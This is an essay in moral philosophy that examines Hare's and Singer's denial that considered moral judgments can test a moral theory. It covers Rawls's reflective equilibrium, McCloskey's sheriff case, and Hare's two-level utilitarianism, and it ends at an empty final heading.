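# Hare's and Singer's denial that considered moral judgments can test a moral theory

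## How considered judgments are supposed to test a moral theory

Moral philosophers propose general theories of what makes actions right or wrong and institutions just or unjust. Utilitarianism, the best known of them, holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total balance of happiness over suffering. People also judge, without any theory, that promises ought to be kept and that slavery is unjust. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) held that a theory must be tested against such judgments, provided people make them with care. His method for comparing the two, reflective equilibrium, is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. The utilitarians R. M. Hare and Peter Singer rejected it. Hare, who taught at Oxford, objected in 1973 that it makes moral truth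 depend on agreement. Singer, who had studied under Hare, argued in 1974 and again in 2005 that these judgments come from religion, custom and evolution, and deserve little weight against a theory with good foundations.

Rawls uses "considered judgment" for a moral judgment that someone makes with care, information and confidence, and without an obvious source of distortion. His critics more often speak of moral intuitions, which are judgments that a person does not infer from other judgments. Singer mostly means quick responses to particular cases. A considered judgment can follow a long inquiry, so an objection to intuitions may not apply to it.

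### The procedure of 1951

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests. His model was inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Inductive logicians collect the judgments about evidence that sensible people make in science and daily life, look for rules that would yield them, and then apply the rules to doubtful cases, rather than deducing the rules from something more certain. Rawls thought ethics could proceed the same way.

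Rawls begins by defining a competent judge as someone who has normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case, keeps an open mind, watches for his own prejudices, and can imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. He leaves the judge's moral opinions out of the definition to avoid a circular argument. He wants to say that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow it, so following it can't be what makes them competent.

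Then he filters their judgments. A judgment counts as considered only if the judge has nothing to fear or gain from it, has looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides, and feels certain of the result. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind, which excludes verdicts on hypothetical cases. Other competent judges must have reached the same verdict on similar cases; if they disagree, none of their verdicts counts. And the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because nobody can honestly test a principle against verdicts reached by applying it.

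Rawls then looks for what he calls an explication of the remaining judgments, which is a set of principles that anyone could apply intelligently and consistently to the same cases and reach those same judgments, case by case. An explication does not analyse what moral words mean or explain what caused the judgments. Rawls thought it did not matter whether they come from insight into moral facts or from emotions with a psychological and social history, whereas Singer's later argument rests almost entirely on their causes.

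A good fit with considered judgments is one reason to accept a principle, and Rawls adds three further tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principle after open discussion. It should settle questions that had puzzled them, such as those about punishment. And it should sometimes prevail when it conflicts with their judgments, so Rawls already lets principles correct judgments in 1951, as well as be tested by them. For example, people often blame others for character traits that those others could not have changed even if they had wanted to. Rawls observes that many people decide the blame was a mistake when they consider the rule that nobody should be condemned for such traits. He would prefer to find a false belief or a narrow bias behind a judgment abandoned in this way, but he does not require it.

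### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls keeps this outline but loosens it. He now also compares moral theory to linguistics. English speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a garbled one without being able to state the rules, and a grammarian tries to find rules that draw the line in the same place. A theory of justice is meant to do the same for our sense of justice. Rawls also places fewer conditions on which judgments count. He sets aside those that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, and keeps those of a person with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. He drops the ban on hypothetical cases and the requirement that competent judges agree, although O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, still relies on that requirement when defending Rawls against the charge of relativism.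 Rawls writes that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the author and the reader count.

This filter covers only the conditions under which someone makes a judgment, not its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could meet every condition and still be confident that killing at random is a duty, and that judgment would pass. Defenders of the method reply that such a judgment should be caught later, when it is compared with theories and arguments, because any advance rule about content would itself be a moral or philosophical claim that needs support.

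The principles of the theory that Rawls tests in this way are those that rational people, each looking after his own interests, would agree on in an "original position", a hypothetical situation in which nobody knows his class, his wealth, his talents or even his idea of a good life. Rawls calls this lack of knowledge a veil of ignorance. It is meant to make the agreement fair, since a man who does not know whether he is rich has no motive to press for low taxes on the rich. Rawls argues that people in this position would reject utilitarianism, which might require some of them to accept worse lives for the sake of a larger total of well-being. They would choose equal basic liberties and a rule that allows inequalities only where these benefit everyone, and in particular the worst off.

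Rawls's argument from the original position relies partly on our moral opinions, so it does not derive just principles from a fair procedure alone. The theorist decides what the people behind the veil know and want, and different decisions yield different principles. The theorist defends a description of the original position partly by showing that each of its conditions is reasonable, and partly by showing that the resulting principles match our considered judgments. If they do not match, we may change the description. Rawls even writes that he wants to define the position so that it gives the desired solution. In context the remark is milder than it sounds, because he wants a solution that is not biased by accidents of birth and bargaining power. Still, a reader who doubts considered judgments cannot use the original position as an independent check on them, since they helped to shape it.

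When principles and judgments clash, we can either alter the account of the original position, and the principles with it, or give up the judgment. Rawls expects to do some of each, going back and forth until the principles and the judgments, "duly pruned and adjusted", agree. He calls this state reflective equilibrium, and new arguments or cases can upset it. Rawls treats some judgments, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as "provisional fixed points". We presume that any acceptable theory will fit them, so condoning racial discrimination would count against a theory. Even these judgments are open to revision. We are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and authority, so we look to the principles for guidance there.

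How far the revision can go depends on what a person considers. In narrow reflective equilibrium, he considers only principles that more or less match his existing judgments, and smooths out a few irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, he also weighs rival theories, the philosophical arguments for and against them, and relevant facts, including those of psychology and economics. This may or may not change his sense of justice radically. Rawls says that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, and Norman Daniels later became its main defender. Nobody can survey every possible theory and argument, so Rawls compares his own view with a handful of traditional ones.

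Considered judgments can concern general principles as well as particular cases, so the method does more than test principles against cases, as a scientist tests a law against observations. In a 1974 address, printed as *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975), Rawls said that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He included first principles and abstract conditions on what a moral view must be like. A person may be as sure that everyone's suffering matters equally as he is that a certain punishment was unjust. Both convictions enter the process, and neither has priority because of its level. This answers the complaint that the method always sides with gut reactions to cases against general moral ideas. A critic who starts from a general principle he finds evident is also, in Rawls's terms, relying on a considered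 judgment.

Most readers take the method to be coherentist, with beliefs supporting one another and none serving as the base. *A Theory of Justice* supports this reading, since Rawls denies there that he appeals to self-evidence at any point and says that justification comes from many considerations fitting together. His earliest work had a different emphasis, and *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* traces a move in it away from foundationalism, the view that justification starts from some claims that need no support from others. A trace of foundationalism may survive, because even an elegant principle changes nothing in the equilibrium until the person reflecting judges it to be right.

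### The sheriff

The test is easiest to see at work in an example from H. J. McCloskey, an Australian critic of utilitarianism. A crime has enraged a town, and a mob is about to lynch half a dozen innocent people. The sheriff can prevent this by framing one innocent man, whose punishment will satisfy the mob. One innocent person suffers instead of six, so the utilitarian total seems to favour the frame-up. Most people who think about the case are confident that the sheriff must not do it. As an argument:

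1. If utilitarianism is true, the sheriff ought to frame the innocent man.
2. The sheriff ought not to frame the innocent man.
3. Therefore utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) calls this a standard way to argue against a moral theory.

Many utilitarians have attacked the first premise. They argue that frame-ups come to light, and that people then stop trusting the courts. Rawls himself, in a 1955 paper, imagined an institution that would authorise officials to convict the innocent whenever they thought it best for society, and he argued that a utilitarian could hardly justify it. Binder and Smith argue in *Framed* that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, meant utility as a standard for public deliberation about policy. Such deliberation needs a public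 that knows the truth, which rules out deceiving it. This may well be right about Bentham, but it is less help to someone who holds utilitarianism as a theory of what each person ought to do, because McCloskey can stipulate that the frame-up will stay secret. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) argued that utilitarianism dictates punishments that the common moral consciousness cannot accept even if it judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them.

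Hare and Singer reject the second premise. They deny that our confidence that framing the man would be wrong, however carefully reached, entitles us to use that judgment against a theory. They need not claim that framing him would be right. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), Singer denies that reflective equilibrium should be the basis for testing moral theories. Sprigge had taken a similar line in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey* (1965), observing that a theory which never conflicted with what comes naturally to plain people could not claim to criticise their morality. That is true, and Rawls agrees, since he too expects theories to correct some judgments. But it shows only that some conflicts should be settled in the theory's favour, not that this one should.

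Sprigge also complained that such examples are often fanciful and lose much of their force as a result. He had a point under Rawls's 1951 rules, which admitted only verdicts on real conflicts of a kind people had had occasion to think about. Rawls's 1971 rules admit the verdict on the sheriff, because a reader imagining the case is calm, has nothing to gain and feels sure. There is a case for the looser rules, since a theory meant to hold in every possible situation has to give acceptable answers in imagined ones too. But people may be least reliable when judging cases that nobody has ever faced.

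### Making true, giving evidence, starting inquiry

Neither premise of the argument is about anybody's judgment. Considered judgments become relevant when someone asks why we should believe that framing the man is wrong. The answer "because careful people judge that it is" can mean three things.

The claim that considered judgments test a moral theory can be understood in three ways. First, the judgments may determine what is right and wrong. Framing an innocent man would then be wrong because people would condemn it after due reflection, and it would have been right if reflection had led them to the opposite judgment. Second, the judgments may be evidence. Whether framing him is wrong would then not depend on what anyone thinks, but a careful judgment would be some indication of it, as a careful witness's report is some indication of what happened. Third, the judgments may be only the starting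 point of inquiry. We have to begin with the beliefs we have, but beginning with a belief is no sign that it is true or that we will keep it.

Rawls's own words do not settle which he meant. In 1951 he selects the judgments most likely to be correct, which treats them as evidence. In 1971 he calls considered judgments in reflective equilibrium a class of facts against which we can check principles. This also seems to treat them as evidence, but the facts are about our sense of justice. He acknowledges a difference from physics, since an astronomer who dislikes an accurate theory of the planets cannot change their motions to fit a prettier one, whereas we can change our judgments. Elsewhere in the book he says that the principles chosen in the original position determine the moral facts. On that view, a hypothetical choice makes moral claims true, although we have adjusted the conditions of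 that choice to fit our judgments. By 1974 he was describing the method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

The comparison with grammar makes the matter even less clear. What English speakers accept on reflection is evidence of what is grammatical in English, but their acceptance is also almost what makes it grammatical, so they cannot all be wrong. Anyone who thinks a whole society can be wrong about slavery therefore needs to know how far the comparison holds.

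The argument from the sheriff works only if considered judgments are evidence. They do not have to make anything true, just as a witness can refute an alibi without having caused the crime. If they are only a starting point, the conflict gives a utilitarian something to think about but not yet a reason to change his mind. The claim that they are evidence, however, needs its own argument. The American philosopher Richard Brandt complained in 1979, in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody had given a reason to think that how strongly a person believes a moral claim corresponds to how credible it is. Singer's 2005 attack is also directed at the claim that the judgments are evidence, whereas Hare objected in 1973 that Rawls had let them decide what is true.

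## Hare's charge that Rawls makes moral truth depend on agreement

Hare made the charge in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, his two-part review in *The Philosophical Quarterly* (1973). According to Kuklick's *John Rawls and R. M. Hare* (2022), the journal's editor, a friend of Hare's, asked him to assess *A Theory of Justice* in 1972. Hare was then the leading moral philosopher in Britain and held one of Oxford's three chairs in philosophy, while Rawls had published nine essays in twenty years. Hare sent back some 10,000 words and concluded that the book would waste a lot of people's time. Rawls never replied in print, though he read Hare's later work closely and noted every slight in the margins. Hare had distrusted moral certainty since the war, when he spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese. He later wrote that seeing how cultures differ had ended his belief in an objective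 moral standard that people know by intuition.

### The argument of the review

Hare thought that Rawls was a subjectivist without realising it. By subjectivism he meant the view that whether a moral claim is right depends on whether people agree with it. The passages that Weissbord, in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, quotes from the review yield this argument:

1. Rawls checks his theory against his own and other people's considered judgments, and treats those judgments as facts that the theory must fit.
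2. So a disagreement between the theory and the judgments counts against the theory.
3. So the truth of the theory depends on its agreement with people's opinions.
4. For the purposes of the book, the only people whose opinions count are the author and the reader.
5. So the question "Am I right in what I say about moral questions?" turns into "Do you, the reader, and I agree in what we say?"
6. So Rawls is a subjectivist, although he claims objectivity for his principles.

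Rawls calls his principles objective because we would want everyone, ourselves included, to follow them if we took up the original position, a standpoint that anybody can share. This deals with people's bias in favour of themselves, but Hare was worried about a bias that Rawls and all his readers share. Hare wrote that as long as Rawls finds enough people with whom he enjoys "a cosy unanimity in their considered judgments", they will think they speak for people generally and congratulate one another on having found the truth.

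The fourth step is a little unfair. When Rawls says that only the views of the author and the reader count, he is most naturally read as inviting each reader to test the theory against his own judgments, not as claiming that two people can settle what justice is. But Hare could drop this step, because by the third step the truth of the theory would still depend on opinion even if Rawls had polled the whole world and fitted his theory to the result.

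Hare's charge can't be answered by saying that Rawls's principles are justified by the agreement people would make in the original position, whether or not any reader likes it. Dworkin explains why in *The Original Position* (1973). Two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say that the second would have agreed before the game to throw in such a hand, but he never did agree, and a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. Saying this only points out that the proposal is fair. Similarly, the original position can at most draw attention to reasons for the principles, and these have to come from the conditions that Rawls builds into it. He says that we do accept these conditions, or that we might be persuaded to by philosophical reflection. So the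 argument still depends on what the reader accepts, although Rawls leaves room for changing the reader's mind.

Hare also complained that Rawls had tailored his theory to his intuitions at every point and would have altered it if its results had not matched them, so the match was no surprise. Rawls admits that he would. A physicist also alters a theory that does not fit the data, but can then use it to predict something that nobody has measured yet, and the prediction may fail. The closest equivalent in Rawls's theory is a verdict on a question about which we have no firm opinion, such as how unequal incomes may be. We have no considered judgment to compare that verdict with, so we can only wait to see whether we come to accept it.

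As Dworkin describes Rawls's method, principles must support our judgments as well as account for them. Suppose we discovered that our everyday judgments about justice all helped to keep one class in power. The principle that this class should rule would fit those judgments perfectly, but nobody would accept it for that reason. We would doubt the judgments unless we found a more respectable principle that also fitted them. A theory can therefore match every judgment and still fail, so the method is more of a test than Hare allowed. He could answer that finding a principle respectable is just one more opinion that Rawls and his readers share.

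### Two readers

Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, apply Rawls's method. Both are calm and well informed, and neither has anything to gain. Both are sure that slavery is unjust. They then consider an inventor who has grown rich by selling a better water pump, and a disabled neighbour who cannot earn a living. Ada is confident that justice requires the state to tax the inventor to support the neighbour. Ben thinks the inventor ought to be generous, but he is confident that taking the money would be unjust, because everyone who bought a pump did so freely.

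Ada and Ben each try utilitarianism and reject it because it would allow slavery if slavery produced enough happiness. Ada settles on equal liberties for all, with inequalities of wealth only where these benefit the worst off. Ben settles on the principle that people own themselves and whatever they make or get by free exchange. Ada rejects Ben's principle because the neighbour will starve if nobody feels generous, and Ben rejects Ada's because they let other people dispose of what the inventor earned. Appealing to the original position does not settle their disagreement. Ada describes people who know nothing of their talents or property, but Ben thinks that people deciding what is just ought to know what they own, so he changes the description. In the end, each person's principles agree with that person's own judgments.

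Ada's theory is roughly Rawls's, and Ben's is close to that of Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, who published *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974. In "Dialogue with R. M. Hare", printed in Magee's *Men of Ideas* (1978), Hare found it curious that two people with such similar backgrounds had written such politically opposed books. He took this to show that we can't depend on people's intuitions agreeing.

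Singer drew a stronger conclusion in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). He argued that, on Rawls's view, if two societies hold very different considered judgments, a different moral theory may be "valid" for each, and there is no sense in which one is right and the other wrong. This follows, he thought, because Rawls treats a theory of justice as a description of our moral capacity, and a description is correct when it fits what it describes. Singer found no room in *A Theory of Justice* for any further kind of validity.

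In reply, Weissbord says that Singer neglects the original position, whose constraints are almost the same for everybody and prevent people from tailoring principles to their own circumstances. But Ben was not trying to favour himself. If he accepts the veil, it hides his property from him, but he can still use his moral convictions to decide what the veil should hide.

O'Neil answers instead that Rawls relies not on intuitions as such, but on judgments that competent judges share. We would be left with relativism only if competent judges in different societies had no judgments in common, which he thinks unlikely, and he calls this a relativism we can accept. If we apply his rule to Ada and Ben, we exclude their verdicts on the inventor, since they disagree about him, and keep only the verdict on slavery, which fits both theories. The rule removes the conflict between the judgments but gives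 us no way to choose between the theories on the question of taxes, where we most wanted a theory. It also makes the result depend entirely on consensus, which is what Hare objected to.

### Does evidence make a theory true?

Ada and Ben show only that one method can justify different beliefs in different people, not that Rawls is a subjectivist. This is true of most methods. Two doctors who have seen different test results may each reasonably arrive at a different diagnosis, and at least one of them is mistaken. When Singer says that two theories may both be "valid", he could mean that each is well supported by what its holder has to go on, or that each is true. Rawls has to accept that both theories may be well supported, but it does not follow that both are true.

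The third step of Hare's argument, that the truth of the theory depends on agreement with people's opinions, has the same weakness. This is subjectivism only if it means that the opinions make the theory true or false. The second step implies only that our verdict on the theory depends on those opinions. A witness's word can count against an alibi without making it false, and considered judgments could count against a theory in the same way. To reach subjectivism, Hare needs another premise, such as that the judgments cannot all be wrong, or that there is nothing apart from them for a moral theory to be true of.

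Rawls came close to supplying this premise himself when he compared moral theory to linguistics. According to *Rawls on Justice* (1975), a review article, Hare objected that a linguistic theory can rightly be tested against what people say when they are speaking carefully, because speakers are the authority on what is correct in their language, but people are not the authority on what is right. Hare concluded that the only "moral" theories one can check against people's moral judgments are anthropological theories about what people think they ought to do. The members' opinions can confirm an anthropologist's report that their society approves of slavery, but they do not show that slavery is permissible there.

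Hare's charge is the best part of his review because it leaves Rawls with an awkward choice. If careful judges' moral judgments have the same authority as speakers' judgments about grammar, then those judges cannot all be mistaken, and Hare is right to call Rawls a subjectivist. If moral judgments lack this authority, Rawls escapes the charge, but the comparison with linguistics no longer explains why anyone should test a theory of justice against those judgments. He can still use the comparison, but only as a model of how to find the principles behind our sense of justice.

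Some of Rawls's defenders have taken this second way. Proveot's thesis (1990) defends the comparison against critics who thought it inconsistent with objectivity in ethics. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, argues that Hare, Singer and even Dworkin gave "reflective equilibrium" meanings that Rawls never gave it. He separates Rawls's descriptive question, which principles account for the judgments of people with normal moral competence, from his normative question, which principles are justified. Rawls had already divided ethical theory into explication and justification in his 1950 doctoral dissertation. On Mikhail's account, the main argument for the two principles of justice in 1971 is that people would choose them in the original position, and reflective equilibrium has the narrower role of justifying the description of that position.

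If this is right, Hare mistook part of Rawls's project for the whole. A description of our moral competence is indeed a piece of psychology, as Hare said, but Rawls also gives an argument for his principles. This correction makes the charge of anthropology look too quick. But the normative argument still depends on opinion, because on Mikhail's own account considered judgments help determine what the original position is like.

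Rawls later moved closer to the view that Hare had attributed to him. In lectures published in 1980, in a passage that Weissbord quotes, he said that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure that constructs the principles, and he denied that the people in the original position are trying to discover such facts. A year later he sketched an account of objectivity in a letter to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Rawlsian Objectivity* (Melenovsky 2019) develops this account, on which moral claims are objective because of fundamental convictions that people could share in wide reflective equilibrium.

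On such a view, moral truth does depend on agreement, but on agreement that people could reach after reflection rather than agreement they have already reached. Everyone alive could be wrong about slavery, since none has finished reflecting. Rawls could not say, though, that people who had finished reflecting and all agreed were still wrong. Hare would presumably have called this subjectivism as well, and a reader who thinks slavery would be wrong whatever anybody concluded has reason to side with him. But neither the 1980 lectures nor the letter can show that the method commits everyone who uses it to this view. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can use reflective equilibrium to look for them.

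### Discovering principles or constructing them

Dworkin thought the method makes better sense if we stop treating it as a search for such facts. Weissbord reports that Dworkin distinguishes two models of fitting principles to judgments. In the natural model, principles of justice are there to be discovered, and intuitions are clues to them, much as observations are clues to the laws of physics. In the constructive model, intuitions are fixed features of a theory that a community still has to build, and they are not evidence that the principles already existed.

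Dworkin prefers the constructive model because Rawls lets us amend a judgment to get a better fit. An astronomer who has made a careful observation that no theory explains should keep it and trust that an explanation will turn up. If intuitions are observations, we should keep them too, and live with the inconsistency in the meantime. A government cannot very well do this. Fairness requires those who exercise power to treat people according to principles that they can state in public and apply to everyone, so a government needs a coherent programme now, and has to give up convictions that no acceptable principle will accommodate. Dworkin adds that the constructive model neither affirms nor denies that our convictions are objectively true.

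Dworkin overstates the contrast between the models, since scientists do throw out observations when they have reason to suspect the instrument. He also replies poorly to the charge of subjectivism, saying that people who reason in this way hold their convictions sincerely. Weissbord objects that sincerity proves nothing, and that Dworkin assumes without argument that the constructive model is compatible with objective moral truth.

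The model escapes Hare's argument because it involves no claim to truth that could depend on agreement. But it supports a weaker conclusion than critics of utilitarianism wanted. McCloskey's example of the sheriff was supposed to show that utilitarianism is false, but on the constructive model it can show only that a community with our convictions cannot consistently govern itself by utilitarian principles. A utilitarian could agree, and regret that the community has such convictions. The model also does not settle what Ada and Ben should do if they live in the same community.

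### Why these opinions should count at all

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), attacked the claim that considered judgments are evidence and left aside the question of truth. He traced Rawls's method to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had proposed something similar for logic. On Goodman's account, we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Brandt says that in ethics this amounts to preferring whichever set of moral beliefs we find easier to believe as a whole. He objects that being firmly convinced of a moral belief gives it no better standing than a fiction, and asks, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Wide reflective equilibrium also requires us to consider philosophical arguments, but Brandt thinks the result may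 still be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices".

Agreement among judges supports a moral claim only if they are more likely to endorse true claims than false ones. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone has judged it, and that a careful judge endorses a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4. One endorsement then raises the odds in favour of the claim from even to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 per cent. Every further independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five endorsements bring them to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. Judges who are only slightly better than chance can therefore provide strong evidence together. But if they endorse true and false claims equally often, each endorsement multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of endorsements changes them. The same holds when one person's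 judgments support each other. Coherence can make beliefs more credible only if they already have some credibility, and Brandt's point is that nobody has shown that moral convictions have any.

This also makes Hare's remark about cosy unanimity easier to defend. The figure of 88 per cent assumes that the five judges reach their verdicts independently. If they all learned the verdict at the same school, the last four endorsements add no evidence and the probability is still 60 per cent. On this reading, Hare's remark doesn't depend on any claim about what makes moral theories true. Rawls's readers may agree because they had similar upbringings, and then their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

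But Hare discounts moral judgments both when people agree and when they disagree. When readers agree with Rawls, he says it is because they are alike. When two Harvard professors disagree, he says that intuitions are unreliable. Each point is fair on its own, but someone who always makes one or the other will never let any pattern of judgments count in a theory's favour, and he needs a further reason to think the judgments worthless. Brandt's reason is that our moral beliefs are largely a product of the tradition in which we were raised. Singer suggested in 1974 that we might assume from the start that they derive from abandoned religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive.

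A defender of Rawls can answer that Brandt's demand is too strong. We cannot certify our rules of inference either without relying on inferences we already accept, which is the difficulty Goodman's proposal was meant to address. If a conviction is a fiction until it is independently certified, logic is in as much trouble as ethics. O'Neil makes a related point when he says that objectivity, in ethics as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. But science has a check that ethics seems to lack. People who reason badly about bridges discover their mistake when the bridges collapse, while a society may reason badly about slavery for centuries without noticing anything wrong. So the comparison shows that we cannot dismiss moral convictions merely because nothing independent certifies them, but not that they are as trustworthy as our inferences about bridges.

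Rawls wrote that any justification must proceed from some consensus. Hare replied that a justification should end in consensus, reached by argument. He quoted Plato's question of how a man who starts from something he does not know can ever turn mere agreement into knowledge. If Rawls meant only that you cannot persuade someone from premises he rejects, Hare agrees. Hare also allows people to agree beforehand on the facts, on the interests of those affected, and on logic, but he objects to starting from agreement on substantive moral questions. O'Neil says that we cannot avoid this, and that every moral argument appeals to some moral consensus sooner or later. Hare thought he could avoid it by relying on what *Moral Thinking* (1984), a review of his later book of that name, calls "linguistic intuitions regarding the logical properties of moral words". O'Neil is wrong if Hare can reach a verdict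 on the sheriff from those intuitions without using a moral premise.

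## Hare's alternative: testing principles by the logic of moral words

Hare claimed that we can settle moral questions using only "logic and the facts", a phrase that Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, quotes from his later work. The logic is the logic of words like "ought" and "wrong", and the facts include what the people affected by an action want. Hare leaves out moral convictions. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) explains that our moral intuitions come from our upbringing and past decisions, so we can always ask whether the upbringing was good and the decisions were right. If we answer by consulting those intuitions, we argue in a circle. He thought that people who balance their intuitions in reflective equilibrium never escape this circle, because they can always find some prejudice to support the answer they want.

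### Two rules for the word "ought"

Hare called his theory universal prescriptivism, after two features he found in moral judgments. One of them, prescriptivity, means that accepting a moral judgment commits a person to acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, for Hare, "I ought to repay him" entails the imperative "Let me repay him", so anyone who sincerely accepts the judgment will repay the money if he can. The obvious objection is that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't do it. Hare first replied that such people either cannot bring themselves to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense.

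Universalizability means that like cases must get like judgments, regardless of who occupies which role. *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) illustrates this with Hare's example of two paintings. We can say that they are exactly alike except that one is signed, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good. If one is better, something else about it must make it better. In the same way, if I ought to keep a promise and you need not, our situations must differ in some way other than that one is mine and the other yours.

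A universal principle can be very detailed, so universalizability does not force anyone to follow simple rules. Burgess-Jackson, in *R. M. Hare (Richard Mervyn Hare) An Annotated Bibliography*, gives Hare's example of the rule that one ought not to lie except when a lie is necessary to save innocent lives. This rule is less general than a flat ban on lying but just as universal, because neither rule mentions any particular person.

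### The debtor's prison

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B would like to imprison A. If he only decides to do it, Hare has no argument against him. But if B says that he *ought* to do it, he accepts the principle that creditors ought to imprison their debtors when they can't get their money any other way. He must then accept "Let C put me in prison", which he probably won't. The argument works even if B owes nobody anything, because the principle also covers the imaginary case in which B is in A's position.

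Hare's 1963 argument depended on what B happened to be willing to accept. By the time of *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare believed that anyone who reasoned properly from the same facts would have to accept the same prescription. Coetzee traces the change to a new claim that nobody can fully know another person's preferences without coming to share them. In *Richard M. Hare*, Baron (2023) quotes a passage in which Hare limits this claim to preferences about what should happen to oneself in the other person's situation. Hare concludes that a conflict between two people becomes a conflict within one person.

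B therefore has to find out how prison would affect A, how the money would affect B himself, and how strongly each of them cares. Then he has to imagine being A, with A's preferences instead of his own. If A is terrified of small rooms and B isn't, B must imagine being terrified of them. Finally, he asks which prescription he can accept for both positions.

Suppose B wants A in prison with strength 4, and A wants to stay out with strength 9. Once B has fully imagined A's position, he keeps his original preference but also has a preference of strength 9 against going to prison if he were A. Any universal prescription must cover both positions, so B cannot satisfy both of his preferences. The stronger one wins, as it would if he wanted to finish a novel but wanted even more to sleep, and he has to give up the claim that he ought to imprison A. If A hardly minded prison (strength 3) and B would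 lose his home without the money (strength 8), B could make that claim.

When more people are involved, B adds up the strengths of all the preferences for each act and subtracts the strengths of those against it. He can prescribe only the act that has the highest total. This is act-utilitarianism (utilitarianism applied to each act separately), except that it counts how far people get what they want, not how happy they are. Munzer (1984) notes in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* that, because only the strength of a preference counts on this view, the Marquis de Sade's wish to torture people counts as much as Mother Teresa's equally strong wish to help the poor.

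Hare was less definite about which preferences to count. He leaned towards counting all of them, but he also adopted Brandt's idea that rational people try to satisfy the preferences they would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone could find out what a person would want with unlimited information.

### Archangels and proles

Nobody can go through this procedure before every decision. Hare imagines an archangel who can, because he knows all the consequences of every act, thinks instantly and has no human weaknesses. At the other extreme, Hare imagines a "prole" (a name taken from Orwell) who cannot do it at all and has to pick up his principles from other people. Each of us has some traits of both. Hare calls the archangel's method critical thinking and the use of ready-made principles intuitive thinking.

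We need such principles partly because we lack time and knowledge. Hare asks us to imagine driving a car without ever having learnt how, and deciding afresh at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. We also cheat when we judge case by case. A man who wants to lie his way out of trouble can easily persuade himself that the lie does him a lot of good and hardly hurts anyone. So we do better with fairly simple principles and strong feelings to back them up. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is sure he ought to lie to the guards, but he still feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

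On this account, intuitions are habits that we should choose for the results of having them, which may differ from the results of following them perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule against adultery with an exception for marriages that are already breaking up. If people applied the exception only to such marriages, it might do more good than a flat ban. But would-be seducers would always decide that the marriage was breaking up, so the flat ban may be the better rule to teach. We should use critical thinking to choose which habits to instil, and Hare concludes that a habit therefore cannot count as evidence against that thinking.

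### The sheriff at both levels

Suppose McCloskey's sheriff is certain that the mob will kill six people if he does nothing, that framing and hanging one innocent man will satisfy it, and that nobody will ever find out. If these people all want to live about equally, an archangel would frame the man, because one person would then die instead of six.

A real sheriff knows none of these things. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the mob will kill the six if he refuses, and a 10 per cent chance that it will kill them even after the hanging. There is also a 30 per cent chance that the truth will come out. If it does, witnesses stop coming forward and people take the law into their own hands, with results as bad as ten more deaths.

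| Expected harm, in deaths | Refuse | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| The innocent man | 0 | 1 |
| Killings by the mob | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Lost trust in the law | 0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Total | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Framing the man is now the worse choice by 2.2 deaths. The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the risk of exposure. If that risk were below 8 per cent, framing him would be better. But a frightened sheriff with a mob outside will find it easy to believe that the framing will never be exposed.

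We therefore also have to ask what sort of sheriff to train. Imagine a hundred occasions on which a sheriff is convinced that a frame-up is for the best. On five of them he is right, and each frame-up saves five lives, 25 in all. The other 95 match the situation in the table, and the frame-ups lose an average of 2.2 lives each, 209 in all. If sheriffs cannot tell the five occasions from the rest, we should bring them up never to consider framing anyone. On this calculation, a utilitarian has good reason to want people to feel the same horror that McCloskey relied on.

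### A dilemma for counterexamples

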